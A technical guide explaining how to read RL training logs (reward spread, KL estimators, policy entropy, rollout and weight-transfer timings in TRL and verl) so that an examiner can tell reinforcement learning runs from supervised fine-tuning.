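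An examiner who doubts the label on a run can check the sign of the loss. Ordinary SFT can't produce a negative loss, so a loss curve that keeps crossing zero came from some other kind of training.

### Reward spread, identical groups and clipping

Three other quantities show whether the rewards provided a usable learning signal and how strongly the trainer updated the policy. Their names are easy to confuse.

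| Quantity | TRL | verl |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of rewards over the whole batch | `reward_std` | not in its standard list |
| Share of groups with identical rewards | `frac_reward_zero_std` | not in its standard list |
| Share of tokens affected by clipping | `clip_ratio/region_mean` | `actor/pg_clipfrac` |
| Share of answers cut off at the length limit | `completions/clipped_ratio` | `response_length/clip_ratio` |

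TRL's `reward_std` measures the spread of rewards over the full batch, so it can be high even when every advantage is zero. With rewards of 0 and 1, this happens when half the prompts get eight right answers each and the other half get eight wrong ones, which gives the largest possible spread. For such rewards, `reward_std` equals √(p(1 − p)), where p is the mean reward, so it adds no information to the reward curve. The spread within each prompt's group of answers is the useful measure. verl-omni's *Training Metrics* (2026), written for training image generators, defines such a metric, `std_mean`, and treats a decline in it as an early warning that the tasks are becoming too easy for the model.

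When all the rewards in a group are the same, their standard deviation and advantages are zero, so the group contributes nothing to the update except through a KL penalty, if there is one. verl-omni suggests that a share of such groups persistently above 0.5 means that the rewards have saturated or the tasks are badly matched to the model. If every answer were right with the same probability p, independently of the others, the expected share in groups of eight would be p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. This is under 1% at p = 0.5, 43% at 0.9 and 66% at 0.95. Real prompts differ in difficulty, which raises the share for the same mean reward.

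The share alone doesn't show whether the answers in each group are all right or all wrong. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) therefore tracks the all-wrong groups separately. Across the checkpoints of two GRPO variants, performance tended to be lower when the share of all-wrong problems was larger. For a verl run, an examiner would have to calculate either share from saved rollouts, which verl keeps only if the developer sets `trainer.rollout_data_dir`.

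Developers also alter the groups to keep this share down, which affects the curves. *Fathom-DeepResearch* (2025) trains a model to search for information. At the end of each epoch (one pass through the data), it removes prompts that the model has effectively solved. The remaining prompts are harder, so the mean reward can fall then even if the model is no worse. When all the attempts at a prompt fail, the method replaces one with a stored success. It also enlarges the advantages of the remaining informative groups, which could raise them above the ceiling of 2.47.

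The clipped fraction is the share of tokens whose probability moved so far from its value at generation that clipping limited the update. With TRL's default of one update per batch, the fraction stays at zero, so a value above zero suggests that the trainer made several updates for each round of generation. SFT has no such metric. The share of truncated answers is a different metric, although both names contain "clip" and "ratio". RLinf also has two similar names: `clip_fraction` is a share, while `clipped_ratio` is the average probability ratio after clipping.

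### Healthy, saturated and failing runs

In a healthy run, the mean reward starts between its lowest and highest possible values and rises, usually fast at first and then more slowly. Many groups contain both right and wrong answers, the gradient norm stays above zero, and scores on separate test problems rise too. The curve is jagged because each step uses different prompts. With 128 prompts per step and rewards of 0 or 1, chance alone can move the mean by several hundredths. Each line of the forum user's log covers only about twenty prompts, and the reward swings between 1.46 and 1.99 with no trend.

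In a saturated run, the average reward is near its maximum, and most groups contain identical rewards. In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) created this condition deliberately by training two Qwen3 models with ordinary GRPO on about 4,300 maths problems that the starting model had answered correctly in all eight attempts. The average score over eight benchmarks rose only from 28.15 to 28.93 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 35.76 to 38.74 for the 4-billion-parameter model.

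The second result shows that a saturated run can still change a model considerably. The larger model's score on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 13.13 to 27.40, while its score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, fell from 38.89 to 31.31. A model that answers a problem correctly eight times in one sample may still get it wrong in another. If its true success rate on the problem is 95%, about a third of new groups will contain at least one wrong answer. According to Manning, training is usually no longer useful once the average reward reaches 1.0. This seems reasonable for a curve at exactly 1.0, but at 0.98, up to 15% of groups could still produce an update.

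Yang and colleagues also tried to recover a signal from these problems. The most effective method was to ask the model for deliberately wrong solutions and put two of them in each group of eight, which raised the averages to 31.53 and 41.22. The log of such a run could show a mean reward stuck near 0.75 and no groups with identical rewards. An examiner might conclude that the model had stopped improving at 75% accuracy, even though the developer had planted the failures.

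Another of their methods added two imaginary zero rewards to each group's statistics, so that eight right answers would each have an advantage of about +0.5. The larger model's average fell to 32.90, below its starting value. Non-zero advantages therefore show that the trainer had a signal for updating the model, but the updates can still make the model worse.

The easiest failure to spot is a reward that stays at zero. Every response in a group then has the same reward, so the advantages are zero and, without a KL penalty, the gradient is too. Verma recommends checking the variation within groups first, then the code that extracts the answer and the reward for correct formatting. A model can solve every problem and still score zero if the scorer fails to find its answers. This case matters to an inspector because the developer has launched a run with a complete RL configuration but has barely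 changed the model.

Verma's run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell is much harder to recognise, because the reward curve alone would look healthy. For this symptom, Verma advises examining the parts of the reward separately and auditing the model's behaviour. TRL makes the first check easy by logging each reward function under its own name. In the forum user's run, a reward for correct formatting was at or near its maximum of 1.0 on every line. More than half of the total reward therefore came from something the model could already do, and only the reward for choosing good database settings left much to learn.

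### One turn or many

A reward curve doesn't show whether the model answered once or acted over many turns. The trainer can give a whole trajectory one score, so a mean reward of 0.6 looks the same whether the model solved arithmetic problems or repaired software in a terminal.

Advantages don't settle whether a run is agentic or single-turn either. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) computes them with the same formula as single-turn GRPO, although each group consists of several versions of the model's next step from the same point in a task. It also has the same problem of prompts whose rewards are all equal. In *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026), which covers models that operate phone interfaces, groups with identical rewards persisted throughout training and their share tended to increase. A model training on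 school maths would produce a similar curve as it mastered its problems.

PPO's advantage calculation disregards the breaks between turns by design. When NVIDIA's software works backwards through a multi-turn trajectory, it skips the text between turns and carries the running totals over to the preceding turn.

In some agentic runs, the length of the task affects the reward curve but can't be identified from it. RLinf divides its `env/reward` metric by the number of steps in the episode. If a robot's success rate stays at 50% while its episodes shorten from 100 steps to 50, the logged reward doubles from 0.005 to 0.01. RLinf recommends using the success rate, `env/success_once`, and logs the episode length separately. verl also has separate `num_turns` metrics, which it prints only for multi-turn runs.

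## KL divergence and policy entropy curves

KL divergence measures the gap between two models, and policy entropy measures the spread of one model's choices. Both come only from the probabilities that models give to tokens, whereas reward curves depend on the scorer. Developers watch both to see how fast a run is changing the policy. An examiner needs to know which two models a KL curve compares before using it. An entropy curve is weak evidence of RL because SFT can produce a similar one.

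### Three quantities called KL

RL software can make three different comparisons, and a log may call any of them simply "KL".

| Quantity | What it compares | Where it starts | How it usually moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference KL | The policy and the frozen reference policy | Zero, if the reference policy is the starting model | Rises over the run, less under a stronger penalty |
| Update KL | The policy now and the policy at the start of the current step | Zero, at every step | Grows with each further update on the same batch, then resets |
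| Engine KL | The training engine's probabilities and the rollout engine's | Slightly above zero | Stays small, unless the two engines drift apart |

Reference KL measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy over the whole run. It normally climbs as training changes the policy, but it can fall. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in stages and kept the original model as the reference policy throughout. In the second stage, with a penalty coefficient β of 0.001, reference KL dropped rapidly towards zero, and the model's score on the 2024 AIME did not improve much. If reference KL is already well above zero on the first line of a log, the run probably continued from an earlier one.

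Update KL, which verl logs as `actor/ppo_kl`, measures how much the policy changes within a single step. If the trainer makes only one update per batch, it measures update KL before the weights change, so the value stays at zero. With several updates per batch, the value is usually small and positive, and it stays roughly level over the run.

Engine KL exists because many runs use one program to generate answers and another to train. Hugging Face explains that the two are mathematically identical but give slightly different probabilities because of numerical precision and hardware-specific optimisations. The answers therefore come from a slightly different policy from the one being trained, which has destabilised some runs. TRL corrects for this mismatch by default when it generates with vLLM. Another training library, Swift, has a setting that records the mismatch without correcting it,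 described in its *training inference mismatch* documentation. The metric alone therefore doesn't show whether the software corrected the mismatch.

Mismatch metrics near zero can be misleading. verl has a mode that saves time by reusing the rollout engine's probabilities as those of the policy at the start of the step. According to the description of a code change to verl, the metrics in this mode could stay near zero whatever the real drift, because the software was in effect comparing those probabilities with themselves. After the change, the metric compares the rollout engine with the current policy in this mode and with the policy at the start of the step in verl's other mode, so two verl logs can use the same metric name for different quantities.

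Ordinary SFT has no rollout, so a developer has no reason to log update KL or engine KL. Either curve is better evidence of RL than reference KL, which a developer could measure for any kind of training.

### Estimating KL from the tokens written

An exact calculation would use the probability of every token in the vocabulary at every position. TRL instead uses an estimator that John Schulman proposed in 2020, which needs only the probability of the token that the model actually wrote:

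π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1

Here π is the token's probability under the policy and π_ref is its probability under the reference policy. If these are 0.5 and 0.4, the ratio π_ref/π is 0.8 and its natural logarithm is −0.223, so the estimate is 0.8 + 0.223 − 1 = 0.023.

Suppose also that the only other possible token has a probability of 0.5 under the policy and 0.6 under the reference policy. The estimate for that token is 1.2 − 0.182 − 1 = 0.018. The policy samples each token half the time, so the average estimate is 0.020, which is the exact KL divergence between the two distributions.

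The estimate is never negative for any token, so TRL's `kl` curve can't fall below zero. A simpler estimator, log(π/π_ref), gives +0.223 for the first token and −0.182 for the second. It has the same average of 0.020, but in a real batch the negative values can outweigh the positive ones. verl uses this simpler form for `actor/ppo_kl`, with the policy at the start of the step in place of the reference policy, so that curve can occasionally dip below zero without the record being corrupted.

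The scale of a reported KL value also depends on the software. TRL averages the estimates over tokens, while some software sums them over each answer. A KL of 0.02 per token becomes 20 for a 1,000-token answer, so an examiner has to know which convention the software follows before calling a value large.

### A penalty in the loss or in the reward

The KL penalty can enter the calculation in two places. TRL's GRPO trainer puts it in the loss:

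loss = policy loss + β × KL

Some software adds the KL penalty to the loss, where it affects the weight updates directly and leaves the rewards and advantages unchanged. Other software, including many PPO implementations, subtracts β × log(π/π_ref) from the reward at each token before calculating the advantages. verl supports either method.

When the KL penalty is subtracted from the reward, verl's `critic/score/mean` shows the average reward before the subtraction and `critic/rewards/mean` shows it afterwards. If β is 0.001 and the two curves are 0.02 apart, the average answer has a total KL of about 20. An examiner can recover reference KL this way, by dividing the gap by β, even if the log has no KL curve. If the two curves are identical, the software didn't subtract a penalty from the reward.

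Where the KL penalty is applied also affects groups in which every answer is right. When the penalty is in the loss, such a group adds only the penalty to the update. He et al. removed these groups from their batches because they could make training less stable by giving the KL and entropy terms too much weight. When the penalty is in the reward, the eight answers in a group might have rewards of 0.98, 0.99 and so on, depending on how far each had moved from the reference policy. GRPO would scale these small differences up into full-sized advantages, and the share of groups with identical rewards could be near zero even though the model had solved every problem.

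### Why a missing KL curve proves nothing

Both TRL and verl leave the KL penalty off by default, and TRL logs `kl` only when the penalty is on. An ordinary GRPO run in either library therefore logs no reference KL unless the developer enables it.

To support leaving out the KL penalty, Hugging Face cites *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* and *DAPO*, which introduced a popular variant of GRPO. He et al. tested β at 0.001 and at zero in the second stage of training, found that the penalty held back the model's scores, and set β to zero for every stage of the models they released.

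A KL curve isn't conclusive evidence of reinforcement learning either. In distillation, a model learns to match a teacher model's probabilities, and the loss is often the KL divergence between the two. The examiner would need to check whether the divergence is measured against a frozen copy of the starting model or a stronger teacher.

### What policy entropy measures

The entropy of the policy at one position in an answer is

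H = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens and p is the probability of each. If two tokens have a probability of 50% each, H is 0.69. At 99% and 1% it is 0.06, and it reaches zero when one token has all the probability. The logged figure is usually an average over the tokens in the model's answers. High entropy means that repeated attempts at a prompt will tend to differ, which RL needs in order to find better answers than the current favourites.

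The starting entropy depends on the model and the sampling temperature. In an experiment by He and colleagues, a run at a temperature of 0.6 began with much lower entropy than a run at 1.0 and learned more slowly. This makes entropy hard to compare between runs, so changes within one run are more informative.

### Entropy collapse

Entropy often falls steeply early in an RL run and then stays near zero, a pattern researchers call entropy collapse. The most detailed evidence comes from *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), in which Cui, Zhang and colleagues trained 11 base models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on maths and coding problems, without a KL penalty or entropy control. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. By update 800, these figures had reached 94% and 93%.

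They found that a simple formula related the accuracy R on test problems to the entropy H:

R = −a exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. Suppose a is 0.2 and b is 0.7. At an entropy of 0.6, the formula gives an accuracy of 34%. As entropy falls to zero, accuracy rises to its maximum of b − a, or 50%. On this account, accuracy improves only as entropy falls, so the model stops learning when entropy reaches zero.

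Two curves that both change quickly and then flatten are easy to fit with two constants, so a good fit alone is modest evidence. Accurate predictions are more convincing. Cui and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 36 steps of runs on the Qwen2.5 models and predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps, with an average error of 0.9 percentage points for maths and 1.2 for coding.

They also derived why entropy tends to fall. In a simplified policy where every token in every context has its own adjustable score, one update changes the entropy by roughly

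ΔH ≈ −η × Cov(log π, π × A)

where η is the learning rate, A is the advantage, and the covariance runs over the possible tokens. The covariance is positive when the tokens that the model already favours also tend to have high advantages. Raising their probability further makes the distribution narrower. When an improbable token turns out well, raising its probability spreads the distribution out. The covariance stayed positive throughout a GRPO run on a 7-billion-parameter model, probably because models are more often right when they are confident. A few tokens accounted for much of the effect. In the model's first training step, the top 0.02% of tokens had an average covariance of 5.65, compared with 0.003 over all tokens.

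Entropy can collapse in agentic training too. In Verma's first attempt to train a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps. A choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.188 when their probabilities are about 95% and 5%, and 0.070 when they are about 99% and 1%. The published plot interpolates between the logged endpoints, so it doesn't show whether entropy fell early or gradually. Verma explains that attempts at the same question became alike and earned similar rewards, which left little signal for training. An examiner can test this explanation on other runs by checking whether the share of groups with identical rewards rose as entropy fell. The examiner can't use the entropy curve alone to tell agentic from single-turn training, because entropy fell in this multi-turn run much as it did in the single-turn maths runs.

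Later work found a looser link between entropy and performance. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 maths problems. In one run, they adjusted an entropy bonus to keep entropy near its initial level. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME kept rising and overtook that of the run in which entropy collapsed.

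Jin and colleagues also calculated rank correlations between entropy and average scores. If lower entropy always went with better performance, these would all be close to −1. The correlation was −0.89 on the LiveCodeBench coding test, but +0.42 on the 2024 AIME, +0.09 on the MATH500 maths problems and +0.63 on IF-Eval, a test of following instructions. They concluded that entropy is not a reliable proxy for performance on most benchmarks. They tested only one starting model. Their result also conflicts less with the earlier formula than it seems to, because Cui and colleagues limited the formula to runs without entropy control and acknowledged that it may not be universal.

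Low entropy alone doesn't show that a run failed or that the model stopped being useful. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several RL methods on models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. One method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet the models still scored 61.0% and 71.0% on MATH500. The best score at the larger size was 77.2%. In a run with a method designed to preserve entropy, MATH500 accuracy dropped from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000, as the model's answers grew to the length limit and almost none contained a final answer in the required format. An examiner would have spotted that failure in the length and truncation metrics.

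### Entropy explosion and control

Developers can try to prevent entropy collapse by adding an entropy bonus, a term in the loss that favours spread-out probabilities. If the bonus is too strong, entropy rises out of control and the model's text becomes increasingly random. In tests by Cui and colleagues, coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, 0.005 held entropy steady, and 0.01 made it explode. Even at 0.005, accuracy was no better than in their other baseline runs. A penalty on reference KL also steadied entropy but lowered accuracy.

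Verma tried an entropy bonus in two versions of the search agent and concluded that no fixed setting works, because the pressure towards collapse changes during training. That seems too general, since Jujie He and colleagues found that a coefficient of 0.005 prevented collapse better than 0.001 and gave higher test scores. They agreed that the right value depends heavily on the data, so they adjusted the coefficient automatically, raising it when entropy was below a target of 0.2 and lowering it when entropy was above. Entropy in their maths model then mostly stayed at or above 0.2. An entropy curve that repeatedly falls to the same level and recovers suggests this kind of automatic adjustment, and an examiner can look for the target in the configuration or the code.

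Clipping also changes entropy. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proved that, under certain conditions, clipping at the lower limit raises entropy and clipping at the upper limit lowers it. The proof assumes random rewards, which contain no information about the task, so a trend in entropy is not evidence that the model learned anything from its rewards.

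Clip-Higher, a common remedy, raises the upper clipping limit, typically from 0.2 to 0.28, so that the probabilities of unlikely tokens with positive advantages can increase more. Entropy rose during training when Jin and colleagues used this setting. When they instead loosened the lower limit to 0.28, entropy collapsed further than under any other setting they tried. In Verma's search agent, Clip-Higher only delayed the collapse.

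Clip-Higher can also raise entropy too far. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, used it to train Qwen3-8B-Base and saw entropy spike between steps 10 and 80. After step 100, entropy remained high and erratic while accuracy levelled off. Most of the entropy growth came from answers with negative advantages. To fix this, they replaced the average reward in the GRPO formula with a quantile, which makes the baseline either 0 or 1 when rewards are 0 or 1. In a group with three right answers and five wrong ones, their setting gives a baseline of 0, so the right answers have positive advantages and the wrong ones have zero advantage. On easy prompts the baseline is 1, so the right answers have zero advantage and the wrong ones have negative advantages.

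About 80% of answers in such a run have an advantage of zero by design. An examiner who read the advantage metrics in the usual way might wrongly think that the rewards had saturated.

Other methods restrict the few tokens that cause entropy to collapse. Cui and colleagues proposed Clip-Cov, which leaves a small random sample of high-covariance tokens out of the update, and KL-Cov, which penalises changes in the tokens with the highest covariance. KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times higher than the level at which it flattened out under ordinary GRPO. The average score over seven maths benchmarks rose from 38.6 to 40.6 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8 to 52.2 for a 32-billion-parameter model. KL-Cov applies its penalty relative to the policy that wrote the answers, so a KL penalty can appear in the log of a run that has no reference model. verl's *Recipe* (2025) provides launch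 scripts for the method.

Verma combined Clip-Cov with Clip-Higher in the fifth version of the search agent. Entropy oscillated, settled at about 0.73, then drifted down towards 0.64 by step 750. Both values are more than three times the first version's starting entropy. Verma also reports later runs in which low entropy accompanied useful learning, and recommends reading entropy alongside validation scores.

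No single entropy curve is typical of RL, because some developers plan its shape in advance. In *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) changed the clipping limits during training to produce three patterns: entropy that rises, then falls; entropy that falls, rises, then falls again; and entropy that oscillates within a narrowing band.

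An examiner can still check an entropy curve against the settings. He et al. found that entropy fell to very small values within a few steps when they made two or four updates per batch, but declined gradually with one. Jin et al. report that with Clip-Higher, the extra updates make entropy rise faster instead. If a configuration has standard clipping, several updates per batch and no entropy control, but the curve rises steadily for hundreds of steps, the log and the configuration may come from different runs.

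### Entropy under supervised fine-tuning

Entropy falls during an SFT run if the example answers are similar in style or the run repeats a small dataset many times, because the model's probabilities concentrate. Entropy may rise if the examples are more varied than the model's usual output. All the studies above measured entropy during RL, so they don't show a typical SFT curve for comparison. A steep early fall that flattens out isn't distinctive of RL, because SFT losses often have the same shape.

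A metric named `entropy` doesn't show whether a run used RL or SFT, because TRL logs it for both. Its SFT trainer calculates entropy on the example text, while its GRPO trainer calculates it on answers the policy has just generated. If an examiner can show that the software measured entropy on newly generated answers at every training step, the generation of those answers (the rollout) is the evidence of RL, whether entropy rises or falls.

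Comparing entropy with the loss is more useful. The SFT loss per token is the average of −log p over the tokens in the examples. Entropy is what that average would be if the tokens came from the model's own distribution. When the model predicts the examples well, the two numbers should be close and tend to fall together. The GRPO loss isn't tied to entropy this way. A log in which the loss falls from 0.9 to 0.6 while entropy falls from 0.85 to 0.6 looks like SFT. If entropy falls by the same amount but the loss keeps crossing zero, the run was probably RL.

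## Rollout workers, environment servers and step timings

An RL run has to generate new text at every training step, while an SFT run reads its text from a file. With 128 prompts, eight answers per prompt and an average of 4,000 tokens per answer, one RL step needs about 4.1 million generated tokens. The extra programs that an RL run needs show up in job scripts and process logs, and the time they take shows up in the metrics.

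### The programs in an RL job

Training software is slow at generating text. When it updates the weights, it can process all the tokens of an existing answer at once, but a new answer has to be generated one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. Developers therefore usually generate answers with an inference engine such as vLLM, the kind of program companies also use to serve finished models to customers.

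Hugging Face publishes a sample job script for training a 72-billion-parameter model with TRL. The script requests five machines with eight GPUs each from Slurm, a cluster scheduler. Four machines run `train_grpo.py`, and the fifth runs `trl vllm-serve --model Qwen/Qwen2.5-72B`, which starts a vLLM server. An SFT script would normally contain only a training command.

An inference server isn't conclusive evidence of RL, because a developer might start one during SFT to evaluate the model, or during distillation to run the teacher. In Hugging Face's example, the server loads the same model as the trainer, and the Python file configures the trainer to get its answers from that server. A job script still only shows what someone meant to launch. The script in this example passes the server's address as `--server_ip`, but the Python file defines only `--vllm_server_host`, so training would stop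 with an error before the first step.

Many RL jobs have no separate machine for generation. When vLLM is enabled in TRL, it runs inside the trainer's process by default. In verl, the `hybrid_engine` setting is on by default and lets generation and training share GPUs. A script with a single launch command may therefore still be an RL job.

The inference engine's statistics can help show whether it was serving customers or generating RL rollouts. When a company serves a model to customers, requests arrive at times it doesn't control, and the model changes only occasionally. In RL, the trainer typically launches a whole batch at once, and the model often changes after every step (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026, *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*). vLLM reports how many requests are running and how many are waiting. If the trainer waits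 for each batch to finish, the number running should jump at the start of a step and drop to zero before the weight update. These figures may be in a separate monitoring database rather than the experiment tracker. verl's *Use Prometheus and Grafana to Monitor Rollout* describes such a set-up, which is off by default.

### Environment servers

Agentic training also needs programs to run the tasks. Prime Intellect, a company that publishes RL software, divides the work between an inference server, a trainer and an orchestrator. According to the company's *The Environment Model*, the orchestrator takes prompts from the dataset, sends them to the inference server and runs tools between the model's turns. It then scores the finished trajectories and passes new weights from the trainer to the inference server.

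Evidence about a single trajectory may be spread across several logs. In NVIDIA's NeMo Gym, an agent server calls a model server, and both call a resources server, which provides the tools and the scoring. NVIDIA's *Observability* explains that each is a separate process with its own logs. NVIDIA offers telemetry that follows a rollout across all of them, but it is off by default. An examiner who receives only the trainer's log may therefore see no trace of the environment. Prime Intellect's settings have a separate log level for the environment workers, so a developer can log the trainer in detail while recording very little about the environments.

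An environment server also logs its own condition. A monitoring guide for Prime Intellect's software, reposted by the directory SkillsMP, lists event-loop lag and the distribution of active tasks as periodic log entries. The event loop switches the server between tasks, and its lag is how long a task that is ready to continue has to wait. High lag means the server is overloaded, so a trajectory may be slow because of the server rather than because the model made a long attempt.

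An SFT run doesn't need these entries unless it includes agent evaluations. But they don't show that the model acted over many turns, because a server can run code just to grade a finished answer.

### Sending new weights to the workers

When the trainer sends a 14-billion-parameter model to the rollout workers at two bytes per weight, each full copy is 28 GB. verl logs the transfer time as `timing_s/update_weights`, which is easy to mistake for the time spent on the training update, logged as `timing_s/update_actor`.

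*RL in the Wild* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study of RL workloads during model development, describes several ways to transfer weights from the trainer to the rollout workers. If the trainer and workers share GPUs, the weights stay where they are or move only a short distance. Otherwise, the trainer can gather the weights on one GPU and broadcast them, or save them to disk for the workers to reload. Saving to disk is slow, and the files could look like unusually frequent checkpoints.

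Transfers between distant machines take longer. In *ROSE*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a system that borrows idle GPUs from a company's customer-serving cluster for rollouts. Sending a model from one cluster to the other took up to 145 seconds, even on a fast network. More than 95% of the weights were unchanged after an RL update, so sending only the changes cut the time to 20 seconds or less. A run whose transfers are much smaller than the model can therefore still be RL.

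A developer may also copy weights to an inference server during SFT to evaluate the model every few hundred steps. A transfer after every step, or every few steps, is much stronger evidence of RL.

### The timings of one step

verl logs these timings, in seconds, with the prefix `timing_s/`:

| Metric | What it times | In ordinary SFT? |
|---|---|---|
| `gen` | Generating the answers | No |
| `reward` | Scoring them | No |
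| `old_log_prob` | Recalculating the policy's token probabilities in the training engine | No |
| `ref` | Calculating the reference model's probabilities | No |
| `values`, `update_critic` | Running and training the critic | No |
| `adv` | Calculating advantages | No |
| `update_actor` | Updating the policy | Yes, under another name |
| `update_weights` | Sending the new weights to the workers | No |
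| `testing`, `save_checkpoint` | Evaluating the model, saving it | Yes |
| `step` | The whole step | Yes |

Not every RL run has all these entries. A run without a critic or reference model should have no timings for them. The only timing in TRL's standard list is `step_time`, which includes generation, so its log may not show how long the rollout took.

Readers can also use the timings to check the configuration. If verl logs 300 seconds for `timing_s/gen` and 0.073 milliseconds for `timing_per_token_ms/gen`, the model generated about 4.1 million tokens. That should match the number of prompts times the number of answers per prompt times the average answer length. A large difference suggests that the metrics and the settings come from different runs, or that the software discarded some of the generated tokens.

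Rollout is usually the longest stage, but its share varies widely. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *RollPacker*, timed GRPO runs in verl on 32 Nvidia H800 GPUs. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with 128 prompts per step, eight answers per prompt and a limit of 16,000 tokens per answer. Rollout took 72% of the time for maths, 66% for coding and 71% for tasks scored by a second language model. Scoring took 5% for maths, 13% for coding and 7% for the model-scored tasks. Training took the remaining 21 to 23%.

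Gholipour and colleagues measured lower rollout shares over the first 60 steps of a run with Qwen3-32B on 16 of Huawei's Ascend processors. Rollout took 49% of the average step on one workload and 58% on another. The first workload reproduced the prompt and answer lengths from a record of customer traffic on Microsoft's Azure cloud, rather than those of an ordinary RL task. The second differed only in its longer answers, so comparing the two shows how the rollout share rose with answer length.

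The task matters even more in the measurements by Zhou and colleagues, who also used verl. Rollout took over 80% of the time for coding but only about 30 to 40% in some video understanding runs. The coding model generated about 9,300 tokens per answer on average, whereas the video model took in about 3,100 tokens and generated only about 170.

RL differs from SFT in that every step includes generation, scoring and an update. No particular share of step time spent on rollouts separates the two. A share of 35% is normal for a task with long inputs and short answers, but would need explaining for long mathematical reasoning.

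Step duration is a weaker clue. Zhou and colleagues report that an RL step often takes minutes and sometimes over an hour, while a step in other kinds of language-model training usually takes several seconds. But a developer can lengthen an SFT step by using a bigger batch, or shorten an RL step by limiting answers to a few hundred tokens.

### Slow trajectories and idle workers

In synchronous training, the trainer waits until the whole batch is ready before it updates the weights. The rollout therefore lasts as long as its slowest trajectory. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *HEDDLE*, express this as

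T = max over i of (queueᵢ + tokensᵢ × t × αᵢ + toolsᵢ)

where i runs over the trajectories, queueᵢ is the time trajectory i spends waiting for a worker, t is the time per token on an otherwise idle worker, αᵢ is the slowdown from sharing the worker with other trajectories, and toolsᵢ is the time spent on tool calls. In single-turn training the last term is zero.

A few trajectories usually take much longer than the rest. In the RollPacker runs, three quarters of the answers had no more than about 1,100 tokens, but the longest reached the 16,000-token limit. Workers that finished early sat idle until the last answer was done. Sheng, Tong and colleagues (2025) found in *Laminar* that the 99th-percentile trajectory was ten times as long as the median in some tasks. They also found that code sandbox response times varied widely because of queues and changing load.

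Agentic rollouts have the same problem. When Zhang and colleagues profiled them in verl with the SGLang engine, the slowest trajectory took over four times as long as the median. In the ROSE measurements of two agents, one playing the simple grid game FrozenLake, at least 75% of trajectories finished in the first 30% of the rollout time, so at most a quarter were still running after that.

Single-turn maths also produces a long tail, so a long tail isn't a sign of an agent, though the cause may differ. Zhou and colleagues found that when a model answered the same image question 16 times, the answers tended to have similar lengths. Zhang and colleagues found that agents' attempts at the same coding task often had very different lengths, since one attempt might pass its tests at once while another failed and needed several rounds of repair. Lengths that vary widely across attempts at the same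 task are therefore a modest hint of feedback from an environment, although random sampling can also produce them.

In a synchronous run, generation time should follow the longest answer more closely than the average, so `timing_s/gen` may jump at a step where `response_length/mean` barely changes. Zhou and colleagues saw such a jump at step 62 of a video run, when a few very long samples appeared. Comparing the two metrics is less useful if most steps contain an answer at the length limit, because the maximum length then hardly varies.

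Methods that developers use to shorten the tail of slow rollouts also change the logs. The RollPacker system starts more rollouts than it needs and keeps those that finish first. In one test it launched 25% more prompts and 25% more answers to each. For a batch of 128 prompts with eight answers each, that means 160 × 10 = 1,600 attempts, of which it kept 1,024. It set aside the prompts that ran too long and ran them in a separate step later, so four short steps came before each long one. An examiner might mistake the regular spikes in step time for evaluations or a change of data.

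Some methods keep generating until enough groups contain answers with different rewards. In one such run, Gao and colleagues counted up to 5.7 times as many trajectories as the configured batch size called for. The inference server's log would contain several times as many answers as the trainer's.

### When generation and training overlap

Asynchronous software avoids much of the idle time by letting the workers generate new answers while the trainer updates the weights. The workers and the trainer usually run on separate GPUs. The drawback is that the trainer learns from text generated by an older version of the policy. Gholipour and colleagues say a batch has policy lag k if the policy from step t − k generated it and the trainer uses it at step t.

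When generation and training overlap, the usual timing shares are meaningless. The verl guide to asynchronous training, updated in May 2026, compares two ways of training a 7-billion-parameter maths model on 32 Nvidia H20 GPUs. In the asynchronous run, 16 GPUs generated rollouts while the other 16 trained the model.

| Average time | Synchronous | Asynchronous |
|---|---|---|
| Whole step | 790 s | 295 s |
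| `gen` | 357 s | 21 s |
| `old_log_prob` | 108 s | no entry |
| `update_actor` | 270 s | 314 s |

Dividing `gen` by the whole step gives a rollout share of 45% for the synchronous run and 7% for the asynchronous one, but half the GPUs in the asynchronous run were used only for generation. The 21 seconds recorded for `gen` in that run are probably the time the trainer spent waiting for samples. The average for `update_actor` is longer than the average step, so the entries can't be separate parts of the step time. `old_log_prob` has no value because the trainer reused the probabilities calculated by the rollout engine.

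In verl's asynchronous mode, the number of prompts the trainer uses between two weight transfers is the product of three settings: prompts per mini-batch, mini-batches per update and updates per transfer. In the example above, these were 32, 4 and 4, which gives 512 prompts. A `staleness_threshold` of 0.5 let the workers start up to 50% more, or 768 in total, minus any left over from the previous round. `data.train_batch_size` has no effect in this mode and defaults to 0, so multiplying it by the number of answers per prompt would wrongly suggest that the run generated nothing.

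Asynchronous logs record idle times and the age of the data instead of meaningful shares. verl logs `trainer/idle_ratio` and `rollouter/idle_ratio`, which show whether the trainer or the rollouter was waiting for the other. Prime Intellect's trainer logs `time/wait_for_batch`, and a high value means generation is delaying training.

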